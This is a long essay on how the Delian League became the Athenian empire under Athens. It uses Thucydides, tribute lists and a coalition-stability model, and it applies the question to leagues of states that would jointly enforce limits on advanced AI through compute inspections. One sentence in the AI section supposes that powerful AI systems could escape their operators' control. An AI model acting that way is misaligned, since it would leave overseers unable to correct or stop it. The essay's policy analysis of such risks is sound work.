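# Alliances and Leagues That Became Empires Under Their Strongest Member

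## What separates a league, a leading state and an empire

Several alliances of self-governing states began as arrangements for common defence or mutual restraint and became empires under their strongest member. The best-known case is the Delian League, an alliance of Greek cities that Athens led against Persia from 478 BC and ruled as an empire within a few decades. Such cases raise the question of whether the strongest state ends up ruling the others when states pool force to restrain a common danger. This question also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), since one way to keep the most powerful AI systems in check would be for several states or companies to police one another.

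Whether a league became an empire depends on how "empire" is defined. Deudney and Ikenberry, in *America's Impact*, list some of the looser uses. Thomas Jefferson's "empire for liberty" meant little more than a large and powerful country, and recent Marxist writing treats global capitalism as an empire in itself. If the word were used that loosely, any league with a strong member would be an empire from the start, and there would be no change from league to empire to explain.

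### Leading and ruling

A league is a standing alliance whose members keep their own governments and share some decisions, forces or funds. Its strongest member is the one with the most usable power, whether or not it formally leads. The arrangement is a hegemony if that member directs the others' foreign and military policy but leaves their internal affairs alone. It is an empire if that member also controls their internal affairs and stops them from leaving.

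Greek writers used *hegemonia* for leadership and *arche* for rule. Wilkinson's *Hêgemonía* (2008) traces the first word to Homer's term for a commander and finds that in all varieties of *hegemonia* the followers obeyed the leader's orders, above all in joint military action. Polly Low's *The Athenian Empire* (2008) points out that Greeks also used *arche* for a magistrate's authority inside a city. Some Greek historians tried to keep the two words apart, with *arche* resting on force and *hegemonia* on merit and conditional consent. A treaty of 314 BC included both kinds of arrangement. Three Greek towns in Sicily stayed subject to Carthage, while the rest governed themselves under the *hegemonia* of Syracuse. The Athenian historian Thucydides, in *History of the Peloponnesian War*, describes the early Delian League in terms similar to *hegemonia*, as leadership over "independent allies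 who acted on the resolutions of a common congress".

Greek writers did not use the two words consistently. Wilkinson cites the classicist John Wickersham, who found the distinction clearest in Herodotus, ambiguous in Thucydides and Xenophon, and missing in Ephorus. The *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* notice of Wickersham's book, *Wickersham, Hegemony and the Greek Historian* (1994), however, argues that Thucydides used the words interchangeably. Athenian inscriptions are no more reliable as a guide. Some refer to "the cities" and others to the cities that the Athenians rule, and scholars have looked for signs that the tone hardened over the decades. Low doubts that this search can succeed, partly because many of the texts have no secure date and partly because the Athenians may have gone on saying "allies" long after they began to behave as rulers. The Greek terms therefore help to define the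 distinction but are poor evidence of when any particular league crossed from one condition to the other.

Michael Doyle, an American political scientist, distinguishes empires from hegemonies by how much the dominant state controls, whatever the parties call themselves. In the preface to *Empires* (1986), which Postcolonial Brittany reproduces, Doyle defines empire as a relation in which a dominant state, the metropole, controls "the internal and external policy" of a subordinate one, the periphery. A hegemonic power controls much or all of the others' external policy but little or none of their internal policy. So a state that decides when its allies go to war is a hegemon, and one that also decides who governs them, or which courts try their citizens, is an imperial power. A summary of Doyle's work from Columbia Law School (2025) uses the phrase "effective political control". The word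 "effective" matters because a city can keep its own assembly and magistrates while someone else makes its important decisions.

Deudney and Ikenberry treat Doyle's definition of empire as the standard one in international relations theory, but their paraphrase adds that imperial rule rests on conquest and superior power. This addition is unhelpful for leagues, because members usually joined voluntarily and a leader can take them over through fees, courts and garrisons without conquering most of them. Doyle's own wording covers that route but does not mention leaving. For leagues, the definition should include the right to leave, because a member that lets an ally run its courts but can take them back next year has only delegated its powers.

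### Five signs of the change

Control is hard to observe directly, and leaders seldom announce that they have gained it. Five changes in how a league works are easier to see.

One way to tell a league from an empire is to look at what happens when a member tries to leave. According to World Politics Review's *With Friends Like These*, the traditional dividing line is the leader's use of force to stop a smaller member from seceding or to compel something else, such as a larger payment. The island of Naxos was the first member to try to leave the Athenian league, and Thucydides reports that it had to return after a siege.

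The exit test gives no result until a member tries to leave. The review of Wickersham argues that Athenian leadership never turned into rule at all, because Athens used force the first time an ally tried to withdraw and would presumably have done the same right after the treaty. That is a guess about what Athens would have done, and it cannot show that the members were already under Athenian control in other respects. Still, a league that no member has tried to leave has not passed the test. Any defensive alliance has reason to fear desertion under attack, so force against a member that deserts during a war is weaker evidence of empire than force against one that leaves after the danger has passed.

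One sign of empire is that the leader controls the common funds. This control can be divided, because different parties may set each member's share, keep the money and decide how to spend it. The Delian League at first kept its treasury on the small island of Delos, where its common congress also met, but the treasurers were Athenians from the start, as Moses Finley notes in an essay that Low reprints. Many historians treat the treasury's later move to Athens as the turning point, while Finley thought it at most a symbol, "a brutal statement of the reality". How the money was spent is probably a better indicator. Athens diverted money meant for common military projects to benefit its own people and politicians, which Wilkinson counts among the steps towards empire. Members can pay tribute, meaning regular payments to the leader or to a fund the leader controls, and still keep a good deal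 of freedom as long as they have a voice in how it is used.

One difference between a league and an empire is whether the other members could still resist the leader if they acted together. Having the largest fleet or army doesn't by itself make the leader an imperial power, since a strong member may well have that on the day a league begins. According to Thucydides, Athens gradually took over the ships of every ally except Chios and Lesbos. He blamed the allies, most of whom preferred paying money to serving away from home and so had neither the resources nor the experience for war when they revolted. Doyle generalizes this, arguing that an account of any empire has to explain the weakness of the periphery as well as the strength and motives of the metropole.

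When a league becomes an empire, its common council either stops meeting or loses the power to refuse the leader anything, and a council without that power can go on meeting for years. Envoys from Mytilene, the chief city of Lesbos, described how Athens' allies lost it when they sought Spartan help for a revolt against Athens in 428 BC. In the speech Thucydides gives them, they say the allies could not unite in their own defence because so many of them had votes. The envoys had an interest in explaining why Mytilene had gone along with Athens for so long, and the words may owe something to Thucydides. Their explanation is still plausible, since a leader facing many small voters needs only to keep them from combining.

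A hegemony crosses Doyle's line into empire when the leader judges disputes or sets constitutions inside member states. Athens required certain criminal cases from its subject cities to go before Athenian juries, and it installed a democracy at Erythrae, a city on the coast of Asia Minor. This kind of control needs officials, and their number is a rough measure of it. Aristotle put the number running the empire at 700, about as many as Athens employed at home. Finley accepted that figure and judged the administration larger, relative to the territory, than the formal administration of Rome's provinces.

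### Why historians date the change differently

These signs do not always appear together. According to Thucydides, Sparta, which led the rival Peloponnesian League, demanded no tribute from its allies but made sure that friendly oligarchies governed them, whereas Athens took ships and money. *Athens and Its Allies* (2023) quotes the historian Donald Kagan's observation that each new treaty gave Sparta control of another state's foreign policy. In a speech that Xenophon records, an envoy named Autocles asked the Spartans how their allies could be autonomous if the terms of alliance obliged them to follow wherever Sparta led. Thucydides still calls Sparta's position a hegemony. By Doyle's standard it was more than that, because Sparta controlled its allies' internal affairs by deciding what form of government they could have.

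Members of the same league can also have different relationships with its leading state at the same time. Chios and Lesbos kept their fleets, and with them what the Mytilenean envoys called "the name of freedom", while most other allies paid tribute. Athens was then closer to a hegemon for those two islands and to an imperial ruler for the rest.

Scholars have proposed very different dates for the birth of the Athenian empire, which Low sorts into three groups. Some date the empire, at least as an ambition, to the league's founding in 478. Hunter Rawlings argues for this reading of Thucydides from a single word, *proschema*. Thucydides applies it to the league's announced purpose of revenge on Persia, and elsewhere it means a pretext covering some other aim. Russell Meiggs placed the change in the 460s and 450s, relying on inscriptions that record garrisons, governors and new constitutions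 in the allied cities. Harold Mattingly redated many of the same inscriptions to the 420s, which makes the harshest forms of Athenian rule a product of the war with Sparta that began in 431.

Part of this disagreement is about evidence. Scholars had dated the inscriptions by the shapes of their letters, believing that an older form of the letter *s* dropped out of use around 445. Mattingly disputed the method, and later work has confirmed his doubts by showing that a decree about the Sicilian city of Egesta, which has the older letter, dates from 418/17. Low cautions that this shows only that the inscriptions could be late, not that they are. But better evidence would not end the disagreement, because the three datings also rest on different ideas of what makes an empire. Rawlings looks to the leader's aims, which none of the five signs measures directly, and Meiggs looks to control inside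 the member states. A historian who applied the exit test alone would date the empire from the siege of Naxos.

Finley wrote that the Athenian empire changed a great deal in half a century, but that it was a mistake to look for a single point on a continuum where it became an empire. He proposed instead to list the ways one state can exercise power over another for its own benefit, such as limiting its foreign policy, interfering in its local affairs, compelling military service, collecting tribute, seizing land and exploiting it economically in other ways. Wilkinson similarly finds no clear division between hegemony and empire, although the two extremes are easy to tell apart.

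There is surely no single date on which a league becomes an empire. A gradual change is more dangerous to a league's members than a sudden one. The Mytilenean envoys claimed that they had followed Athens willingly while it led on equal terms, and became alarmed only as it turned from fighting Persia to subduing its allies. By then most of the other cities had lost the means to help.

### The same question about AI

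Developers train the most capable AI systems on enormous quantities of data, and these systems can already do much of the work of skilled people in fields such as software and mathematics. People propose restricting them because they fear that such systems could help people carry out devastating attacks, or could escape their operators' control. AI limits are agreed restrictions on building or using the most capable systems. They might cap the size of a training run, require outside tests before a company uses a new system, or halt some lines of research until better safeguards exist.

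Any such limit must apply to something inspectors can check, and the usual candidate is compute, the chips and data centres that developers need to train and run AI systems. Compute is easier to track than ideas or software, which cross borders in seconds and leave little trace. Advanced chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, only a few companies make them, and a large data centre uses enough electricity to be hard to hide. Whoever controls the supply of chips can also withhold them from a state or company that breaks the rules. Limits on compute are still imperfect. Better methods let developers get the same result from fewer chips, so a fixed cap grows weaker each year, and anyone who copies a finished system can run it on far less hardware than it took to train.

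Somebody has to check for breaches and punish them. This could be a single authority with the power to overrule every state and company. Under distributed enforcement, several states or firms do the work together without a central ruler. They might inspect one another's data centres, share intelligence about secret projects, and jointly cut off chips to a member that cheats. Such an arrangement among states would be a league, and its strongest member would probably be the state with the most compute and the best AI systems.

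The five signs also apply to a league of states that agree to limit AI, but the exit test needs more care. A Greek city that left its alliance took away its ships or its money. A state that leaves an agreement on AI limits may go on to build what the agreement exists to prevent, so the remaining members would have grounds to stop it even if none of them wanted an empire. Force against a departing member would therefore be weaker evidence of empire than it was at Naxos. It would matter more whether the strongest member accepts the same inspections as everyone else, and whether the common council or that member alone decides that somebody has broken the rules.

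People who draw lessons from the historical leagues fall roughly into three groups. Some think that shared enforcement ends in rule by the strongest member. Others think that rules and rival powers can restrain it. A third group thinks that weaker members often accept the strongest member's leadership, and that such leadership is worth having.

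## How the Delian League became the Athenian empire, 478 to 404 BC

### The terms of 478

The Greeks who repelled the Persian invasion of 480 and 479 BC fought as an alliance under Sparta, then the strongest power in Greece. They wanted to continue the war and free the Greek cities around the Aegean that Persia still held or claimed, but the Spartan commander, Pausanias, behaved so badly that they turned against him. Thucydides says the allies gave Athens the leadership voluntarily, but Low notes that Herodotus implies the Athenians manoeuvred the Spartans out.

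Athens was the obvious replacement because it already had the largest fleet. A few years earlier it had spent a windfall from its silver mines on 200 warships. Lisa Kallet and John Kroll, in *The Athenian Empire* (2020), explain why a naval league needed more organisation than earlier Greek alliances. On land, allied soldiers brought their own armour and food and went home when the threat had passed. The Athenians wanted a fleet that would go out every summer, which required a common fund to pay for ships, repairs and rowers.

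The Athenians decided which cities would supply ships and which would pay money. Athenian officials called the Treasurers of the Greeks received the payments, which were first assessed at 460 talents a year. According to a history of the Athenian constitution written in Aristotle's school about 150 years later, the founders swore to have the same friends and enemies and sank lumps of iron in the sea to seal the oath. Historians usually take this to mean that the oath would hold until the iron floated, that is, for ever.

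Athens set the members' contributions and supplied the league's treasurers from the start. No surviving source mentions a limit on how Athens could use these powers or a procedure for members to leave.

### The first campaigns and the first revolts

The league's first target was Eion, a town on the river Strymon in Thrace that the Persians still held. The Athenian general Cimon captured it and enslaved the inhabitants. The Athenians then enslaved the people of the island of Scyros and settled it themselves. Next they fought Carystus, a city in the south of Euboea that had taken Persia's side in 480, and forced it to join the league. After that they besieged Naxos. The historian P. J. Rhodes dates all four events to the 470s in *From League to Empire* (1993).

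Thucydides calls Naxos the first allied city that Athens subjugated in breach of the original agreement. The Athenians could have replied that Naxos had broken a permanent oath and that Persia was still dangerous. Cimon destroyed the main Persian fleet only in the 460s, at the river Eurymedon in southern Asia Minor. Naxos is therefore a doubtful case for the exit test.

Thasos is a much clearer case. This rich island off the Thracian coast revolted in about 465, after the Eurymedon, in a quarrel with Athens over its trading posts and a mine on the mainland. Sparta secretly promised to help by invading Athenian territory, but an earthquake and a revolt of its own serfs kept its army at home. Thasos held out for more than two years, then had to pull down its city wall, surrender its ships and mainland possessions, and pay tribute. Rhodes observes that Athens involved the allies in this war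 but pursued its own interests. Unz (1985), in *The Surplus of the Athenian Phoros*, estimates that the siege probably cost 1,500 to 2,000 talents, more than three years of tribute at the original rate. If that estimate is roughly right, and league funds paid for the siege, the members financed the defeat of one of their own in a dispute that had nothing to do with Persia.

### How payment disarmed the allies

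According to Thucydides, allies revolted mainly because they had fallen behind on the money or ships they owed, or had failed to provide military service. The Athenians enforced these obligations strictly, and the allies disliked continuous campaigning. Most allies that owed ships therefore arranged to pay money instead, an exchange known as commutation.

The money went mainly on wages. A trireme, the standard warship of the time, carried about 200 men. At one drachma a day each, roughly what a skilled labourer earned, the crew cost 6,000 drachmas, or one talent, for a thirty-day month. The original 460 talents would have kept about 57 ships at sea for a campaigning season of eight months. Unz thinks that rowers earned only half a drachma a day in the league's early decades and a full drachma by the time of the war with Sparta. At the lower rate, 460 talents would have paid for about 115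 ships.

Neither figure comes close to the 200 ships that Cimon led at the Eurymedon. Even at half pay, a fleet that size would have cost 800 talents for a full season. Athens could make up some of the difference from plunder and ransoms, but in the early years it also needed ships that the allies had built. This gave those allies some influence, which they lost as they switched from supplying ships to paying money.

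In a hypothetical league, Athens has 100 ships and ten allies have ten each, so the allies can match Athens if they act together. If one ally then pays instead of serving, and Athens uses the money to man ten more ships, the league still has 200 ships and is no weaker against Persia. But Athens now has 110 ships and the allies have 90. Once five allies are paying, Athens has 150 ships and the allies have 50.

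Each ally's decision to give up its ships was reasonable on its own. A city with ten ships could never have beaten a fleet of a hundred, so it lost little security by giving them up and spared its men months of rowing. The decision mostly hurt the other allies, who could no longer count on those ships if they ever needed to resist Athens. No ally had much reason to keep a fleet for the sake of the others, and it had even less once enough of them had given theirs up.

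The change was also hard to reverse. A city with enough money could build new hulls within a year or two, but it had to pay tribute to the league every spring, and its crews needed long practice to row a trireme in battle. The Athenians got that practice at the allies' expense. Plutarch, a Greek biographer of the Roman period, reports that Pericles, the leading Athenian politician of the mid-century, kept sixty triremes at sea for eight months a year to give citizens paid work. Thucydides thought the allies had "themselves to blame" for their weakness.

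His verdict is fair to the mid-sized cities that could have kept a few ships and preferred not to. Plutarch supports it, writing that the allies lost interest once the Persians had gone and wanted only to farm in peace, and that Cimon accepted money or empty ships from anyone unwilling to serve rather than coerce them. But the verdict is unfair to the smallest members. In the 430s the island of Rhenaea, next to Delos, paid 300 drachmas a year, enough to pay one crew for a day and a half, and so small a place could hardly have manned a trireme. The verdict also doesn't fit Thasos, which lost its fleet because it was defeated.

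### The treasury in Athens

In the 450s the league sent a large force to help Egypt revolt against Persia. According to Thucydides, the Persians destroyed almost all of it, some 250 ships, though other ancient writers give lower losses. The treasury moved from Delos to Athens at about the same time, and fear of a Persian raid on an undefended island would have been a respectable reason for moving it. Thucydides does not mention the move, so historians date it from inscriptions. From 454/3 (the Athenian year ran from summer to summer), the Athenians set aside one-sixtieth of each city's tribute for their goddess Athena and carved the amounts on marble. The quota lists for the first fifteen years are on a single slab about three and a half metres high, which stood on the Acropolis, the citadel of Athens.

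Driscoll (2018), in *The Making and Meaning of the Athenian Empire*, suggests a further motive for moving the league's treasury from Delos to Athens. Several allied cities had put up treasury buildings on Delos, probably between 478 and 454. Driscoll reads these as declarations of loyalty to the Greek cause that also disputed Athens' claim to own it. In Athens, the allies could not build rival monuments. The remains are poor and the argument depends on inferring motives from architecture, but it would help to explain why the treasury never returned to Delos.

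The league's treasury did not return to Delos when the danger from Persia passed. Fighting stopped in about 450, whether or not the two sides signed a formal treaty, and the league lost its stated purpose. The tribute quota list for one year around this time, perhaps 449/8, is missing. Some historians have inferred that Athens suspended the tribute or diverted it. A more recent suggestion links the gap to a scandal in which the Athenians executed the league's treasurers over missing money. Whatever happened that year, collection then resumed. According to Plutarch, Pericles spent the accumulated reserve, apparently about 5,000 talents, on the Parthenon and other public buildings in Athens.

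The cities of Euboea revolted in 446, the first major challenge to Athens after the peace. Pericles reconquered the island. The Athenians expelled the people of Hestiaea, in the north, and took their land, but settled with the other cities by agreement. The decree for one of these, Chalcis, survives almost complete, and Lambert (2017) translates it and explains each clause in *Two Inscribed Documents of the Athenian Empire*. Every Chalcidian man of military age had to swear not to revolt, to denounce anyone who did, to pay whatever tribute he could persuade the Athenians to accept, and to obey the Athenian people. Anyone who refused lost his civic rights and his property. Chalcis could still call its own officials to account, but cases that might end in exile, death or loss of rights could be appealed to an Athenian court. Athens also kept the hostages it had taken.

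The Athenians also swore an oath, promising not to expel the Chalcidians, lay waste to their city or punish anyone without trial. But the Athenian people could authorise the punishments that the oath ruled out, and the oath held only as long as Chalcis obeyed.

Some Athenians also made large personal profits from Euboea. Athens confiscated land there for its own settlers, and rich men built up estates. After 415, the city seized the property of Oionias, a convicted Athenian whose holdings on the island were worth more than 81 talents. By comparison, Chalcis, one of Euboea's four main cities, paid three talents in tribute in 442/1.

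### Samos, the war with Sparta and the end

In 440 Samos, Chios and Lesbos were the only allies that still had sizeable navies. That year Samos fell out with its neighbour Miletus. Athens intervened by setting up a democracy on Samos, and the Samians who opposed it led a revolt. They manned some seventy ships at short notice. Athens assembled more than 215 against them, with help from Chios and Lesbos. After a nine-month siege Samos gave up its ships, pulled down its walls and agreed to repay the cost of the war, at least 1,200 talents, in instalments. It seems to have still been paying 25 years later.

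Chios and Lesbos thus helped remove the one state that could have given them much support against Athens. Thucydides does not say whether they hesitated. When the Lesbian city of Mytilene revolted in 428, it fought almost alone, and after its defeat Chios and the small Lesbian city of Methymna were the only allies that still had their own ships.

By then Athens had been at war with Sparta for three years. Pericles had told the Athenians at the outset that their strength lay in the allies' money and that they must keep the allies under firm control. As the war went on, Athens tightened tribute collection and then raised the amount. A decree of about 428 to 425, translated in Attic Inscriptions Online's *Decrees about the tribute of the Delian League ("Kleonymos' Decree")*, required every city to appoint its own tribute collectors and the Athenians to announce publicly which cities had paid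 in full, in part or not at all.

The large increase in tribute came in 425/4, on the ground that the tribute had become too little. Heralds summoned envoys from every city to Athens, where Athenian assessors fixed the new rates and a new court, probably of a thousand jurors, dealt with disputes. No city was to pay less than before unless its land could not support the payment. The Athenian officials responsible faced fines of up to 10,000 drachmas each if they neglected the work. Every city also had to bring a cow and a suit of armour to Athena's festival. Attic Inscriptions Online's *Decrees about reassessment of tribute of the Delian League, 425/4 BC*, compares some of the new rates with those of the 430s. Naxos went from 6 talents 4,000 drachmas to 15 talents, Chalcis from 3 talents to 10, and Eretria, also on Euboea, from 3 to 15. The new rates totalled at least 1,460 talents.

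Athens probably never collected all of that. The list includes 15 talents from the island of Melos, which had not joined the league and, as Unz notes, had apparently just resisted an attempt to make it join. The procedure matters as much as the sum, because the allies were in a weaker position to contest it than in 478. Athenians fixed the first assessment too, but the allies then had their own congress and most of the larger ones had fleets. In 425 they could send envoys to plead before an Athenian court.

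The empire broke up only after Athens lost much of its navy in 413, when a huge expedition to Sicily ended in the destruction of the fleet. In about the same year, Athens replaced the tribute with a 5 per cent tax on seaborne trade. Many allies revolted in 412. Euboea followed in 411, which alarmed the Athenians even more than the Sicilian disaster had, because they depended on the island for food. Sparta was by now building fleets with money from Persia, the enemy the league had been founded to fight, so a city that rebelled could hope for naval help that Thasos and Samos had never received. The allies had not managed to restrain Athens by themselves at any point after the 460s, and it was Sparta that finally defeated Athens in 404 and dissolved the empire.

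### Two sets of tribute figures

Thucydides gives 460 talents of tribute for the first assessment and an average of 600 a year by 431. The quota lists provide a check, since a city's payment should be sixty times its quota, and they give lower totals. Lambert puts the annual total in the lists at about 350 to 400 talents before the war. Unz accepts no more than 390 and works backwards to an estimate of 200 to 250 for 478. Thucydides' figures therefore look about 200 talents too high at both dates.

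The standard collection of the lists proposes that Thucydides' 460 talents include the value of the ships that some allies supplied, and that his 600 include other overseas income. Unz objects that Thucydides uses the word for tribute, *phoros*, specifically for money as distinct from ships. Lambert suggests that Thucydides may be giving what Athens assessed, while the lists record what it collected. This explanation is simpler, but it would mean that the allies were paying only about two-thirds of what they owed in the 430s, which is hard to reconcile with Thucydides' account of strict collection.

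Unz argues that both sets of numbers are right but measure different things. The allies paid roughly what Thucydides reports, but Athenian squadrons, garrisons and shipyards spent part of it locally, and Athena received her sixtieth only on the surplus that reached Athens. Unz supports this mainly by calculating what the league must have spent between 478 and 450. Unz estimates 5,500 talents for four large campaigns, 1,500 to 2,500 for wars against rebels, and enough for patrols, new ships and smaller wars to bring the total to at least 10,000. If tribute rose from 460 to about 560 talents over those 29 years, it averaged 510 and brought in about 14,790. That leaves nearly 5,000, close to the reserve that Pericles is supposed to have spent. Unz treats the close match as luck and claims only that the figures are compatible. The 300 to 350 talents a year that the lists suggest would have brought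 in about 10,000 at most and left almost nothing.

The costs in this calculation are rough guesses, especially the 3,500 talents for Egypt, but the lower income figure could be right only if they were badly wrong. Unz is less convincing on what the lists do record. Thasos, for example, paid about 3 talents a year until the mid-440s and then 30. Unz points out that a squadron of seven ships stationed there would have used up 28 talents in a season, almost exactly the increase. But the squadron appears in Thucydides only in 424, some twenty years after Thasos stopped paying the lower rate, and by then rowers' pay had probably doubled.

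Unz also cites a decree proposed by Kleinias, which Unz takes to require the cities to send account books with their tribute. They would have needed such books to claim credit for local spending. But the translation in Attic Inscriptions Online's *Decree about tribute of Delian League ("Kleinias' decree")* suggests that each city had to write down the tribute it was sending and seal the tablet, so that the people carrying the money could not cheat. A single figure would have been enough for that.

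The lists probably understate what the allies paid, but it is unclear by how much or why. If Unz is right about the local spending, the allies were also paying for the garrisons and squadrons that controlled them. But having allies pay money instead of supplying ships worked at either level of income. Even 390 talents would have paid the crews of 48 ships for eight months at a drachma a day per man, or 97 ships at half that rate.

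### Dating the five signs

The five signs of a change from league to empire appeared at Athens over about half a century.

| Sign | Earliest evidence | Hard to dispute by |
|---|---|---|
| Force against a member that leaves | Naxos, 470s | Thasos, about 465 |
| Leader controls the common funds | Athenian treasurers, 478 | Treasury in Athens by 454, and spent on its buildings from the early 440s |
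| Members could no longer resist together | Thasos loses its fleet, about 463 | Samos loses its fleet, 439 |
| Council gone or powerless | Chalcis swears obedience to Athens alone, 446 or 424/3 | Athens alone raises the tribute, 425 |
| Leader judges cases and sets constitutions inside member states | Democracy at Erythrae, late 450s | Appeals from Chalcis, 446 or 424/3 |

The end of the council is the hardest to date because no source records when it last met. The best clue is the wording of loyalty oaths. In the late 450s the new council at Erythrae swore loyalty to the Athenians and the allies, whereas the Chalcidians swore loyalty only to the Athenians. This suggests that the allies no longer needed to be mentioned as a body. The difference may also reflect local circumstances, since Chalcis had definitely revolted and lay much closer to Athens.

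Mattingly proposed the later date for the Chalcis decree, linking it to a campaign in Euboea in 424/3 that Thucydides does not mention. He cited a joke in a comedy of 424 about a Chalcidian revolt, and the decree's mention of Hierokles, a religious expert whom comic poets were mocking in about 421. Lambert finds neither case decisive but prefers 446. The decree fits Thucydides' account of that year's settlement, in which Athens expelled the people of one Euboean city and came to terms with the rest. A promise not to expel the Chalcidians would also have meant most to them just after they had seen their neighbours expelled.

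The dates of other decrees have changed, or may yet change, in the same way. Unz (1985) followed the usual date of 448/7 for the decree of Kleinias, but Attic Inscriptions Online now dates it to 425/4 or a little later. Historians have dated a settlement with Colophon, in Asia Minor, to either about 447 or 428/7, and regulations for Miletus to either about 450 or the 420s. They have also dated a decree that imposed Athenian coins, weights and measures on the allies to both periods. The date of the Egesta decree changed from 458/7 to 418/7 after the physical examination of the stone on which Vickers (1996) reported.

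If the disputed decrees date from within a few years of the peace with Persia, Athens built a system of control when it had no emergency to justify one, whereas if they date from the 420s, much of that system was a response to the cost of the war with Sparta. The dating mainly affects the signs of empire that concern the council and internal control. The revolts of Naxos, Thasos and Samos are dated from Thucydides' narrative, not from the decrees. The quota lists and the reassessment of 425/4 can also be dated independently, because the lists are numbered and the reassessment names that year's chief magistrate. Even if every disputed decree belonged to the 420s, Athens had already used force against members that left, taken over the treasury and removed the main rival fleets before the war with Sparta began.

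### Slide or design

Historians also disagree about whether the Athenians intended the league to become an empire. Rhodes argues that it began as an alliance of willing members who took their own autonomy for granted, and that its aim was to protect free Greeks and liberate the rest. On this view, it became an empire through a series of decisions, each prompted by particular circumstances. Kallet (2013), in *The Origins of the Athenian Economic ARCHE*, argues that the Athenians exploited the league from the start, using its ships and money between 478 and about 465 to acquire territory, resources and profits for themselves, above all in Thrace, beginning with Eion. Kallet connects this with what Athenians had been trying to do abroad for generations before the league.

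The early campaigns strongly support Kallet's case. Eion gave access to the Strymon valley, which was rich in silver and where local tribes began striking large silver coins in the 470s, just after the Persians left. Scyros became Athenian land, and the war with Thasos won Athens a mine. Rhodes grants that Athens' own advantage was already as prominent as opposition to Persia in the events that ended with Naxos. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because cities can join an alliance willingly while its leader is already using it for profit.

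The evidence does not establish that Athens planned to rule its allies. Most of what survives about the first decades comes from Thucydides, who wrote with the empire's later history in view and chose his facts to explain its growth. If he did think that revenge on Persia was only a pretext, he may have reached that conclusion decades after 478. Driscoll criticises both accounts for leaving out the allies' willing participation, which he thinks continued even into the 420s. Lambert adds that Athens tended to take a hard line almost from the beginning and that its treatment of each ally depended on local conditions, so a steady progression from mild to harsh is too simple a description.

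Once cities could pay instead of serve, and Athens could spend their payments on its own fleet, naval power shifted towards Athens each year, whether or not anyone there planned or wanted an empire. The Athenians' desire for land and silver probably made them quicker to use this advantage. A less greedy leading city would have gained the same advantage under the same terms, and its allies would have had to rely on its restraint.

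## The view that shared enforcement ends in rule by the strongest member

The most pessimistic reading of Athens' history is that any league able to enforce its own rules will end up controlled by its strongest member. The best argument for this view applies even to a leader that is not greedy and intends to keep its word.

### How enforcement strengthens the enforcer

A league needs ships, soldiers, inspectors or some other means of making members comply, because disapproval alone cannot restrain a determined member. The strongest member usually supplies most of these means. It has more to begin with, and can add to a large force more cheaply than a small state can build one from nothing. The smaller members also have little reason to offer much, since they know the strongest will probably act whether or not they contribute.

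Enforcement then widens the gap between the strongest member and the others. The strongest member's crews and officers get the practice, its shipyards get the orders, its inspectors learn how the other members defend themselves, and it keeps the equipment after each campaign. If the other members pay for this, as most of Athens' allies did, they are financing a force that the leader can use against them.

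The other members are also likely to react too late. While they can still stop the leader by acting together, it has usually given them little reason to, and a quarrel would weaken the league against the danger it was formed to meet. Each member would also prefer that another take the risk of resisting first. By the time the leader is plainly a threat, they may no longer be able to resist.

The weakest step in this argument is the claim that enforcement makes the enforcer stronger. That happens only if the other members pay for the campaigns, or if the leader gains more from them than it spends. Athens had both advantages, through tribute and conquest. A leader with neither would lose money and lives in each campaign, and would probably fall behind allies that stayed at home and invested.

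### Coalitions without binding promises

In *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin use a simplified model to work out precisely how far ahead the strongest member must be before a league breaks. They published a revised version of the model in 2008. Each player has a fixed amount of power, which they illustrate with guns, and a group's power is the sum of its members' power. Any group with more than a set share of the total, which is always at least half, can eliminate everybody else and divide a fixed prize among its members in proportion to their power. Eliminated players cannot return. Nobody can make a binding promise, so the winners are then free to turn on one another.

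The players in the model are individuals, but Acemoglu and colleagues allow a group to count as one player if it has solved its internal collective-action problems and has well-defined preferences. The model can therefore cover states, though it fits some badly, such as Samos in 440 BC, whose citizens were divided over the democracy that Athens had set up there.

In this model, a coalition lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that it contains no smaller self-enforcing group strong enough to expel the rest. Because the definition refers to itself, one applies it starting with the smallest groups. A single player is self-enforcing because there is nobody left to expel. From there one can work out which pairs are self-enforcing, then which groups of three, and so on.

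Under majority rule, a coalition of two is almost never self-enforcing. Unless the members have exactly equal power, the stronger one holds more than half of their combined power and can expel the weaker one and keep the whole prize.

Three members can hold together because pairs are unstable. If two of them together have enough power to expel the third, the weaker of the two refuses to take part because it can see that its partner would expel it next. The third member is therefore safe even though nobody has promised to protect it. This protection disappears once one member has more power than the other two combined, because that member no longer needs a partner.

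In larger groups the strongest player does not always win. With powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the three weaker players expel the strongest. Together they have 12 against its 10, and they form a self-enforcing group because none of them outweighs the other two. With powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the three strongest expel the weakest. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the most powerful player is left out unless it can win alone or is weak enough to belong to a smaller self-enforcing coalition. A player facing exclusion might choose to "give up their guns" so that others would accept it as a partner.

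These results count against any general law that the strongest member ends up ruling, but they support the point about reacting late. If the player with 10 gains 10 per cent a year on the others, the other three can expel it this year or next year. After two years it has 12.1, which is more than the three combined, and they can no longer expel it.

### A worked example with three members

In a league whose members have powers of 6, 8 and 13, a majority is more than 13.5 of the total 27, so no member has one alone. The member with 13 could expel the weakest with the help of the member with 8, but it would then hold more than half of their combined 21 and could rule alone, so the member with 8 refuses. The weakest member refuses a pact with the strongest for the same reason. The two weaker members have 14 between them and could expel the strongest, but the member with 8 would then hold a majority,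 so the member with 6 refuses. All three therefore stay together.

The league fails when the strongest member's power passes 14, the combined power of the other two. A higher threshold for expulsion raises that point. If a group needs more than 60 per cent of the total power to expel the rest, the strongest member can rule alone once its power *x* satisfies *x* > 0.6(*x* + 14), or *x* > 21. In general, with a threshold *α*, the strongest member needs more than *α*/(1 − *α*) times the others' combined power. That multiple is 1 under majority rule, 1.5 at 60 per cent and 3 at 75 per cent.

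The model holds power fixed. If the strongest member instead starts at 13 and gains 10 per cent a year on the others, it reaches 14.3 after one year, 20.9 after five and 23.0 after six. The league then fails in year 1 under majority rule and in year 6 under the 60 per cent rule, so the higher threshold delays the failure by five years but does not prevent it.

The higher threshold also has a drawback, because it protects the strongest member from the other two. If the members' strengths are 6, 8 and 13, the two weaker members together hold about 52 per cent of the total, which is a majority but less than 60 per cent. They can no longer expel the strongest member, even if they expect it to take over.

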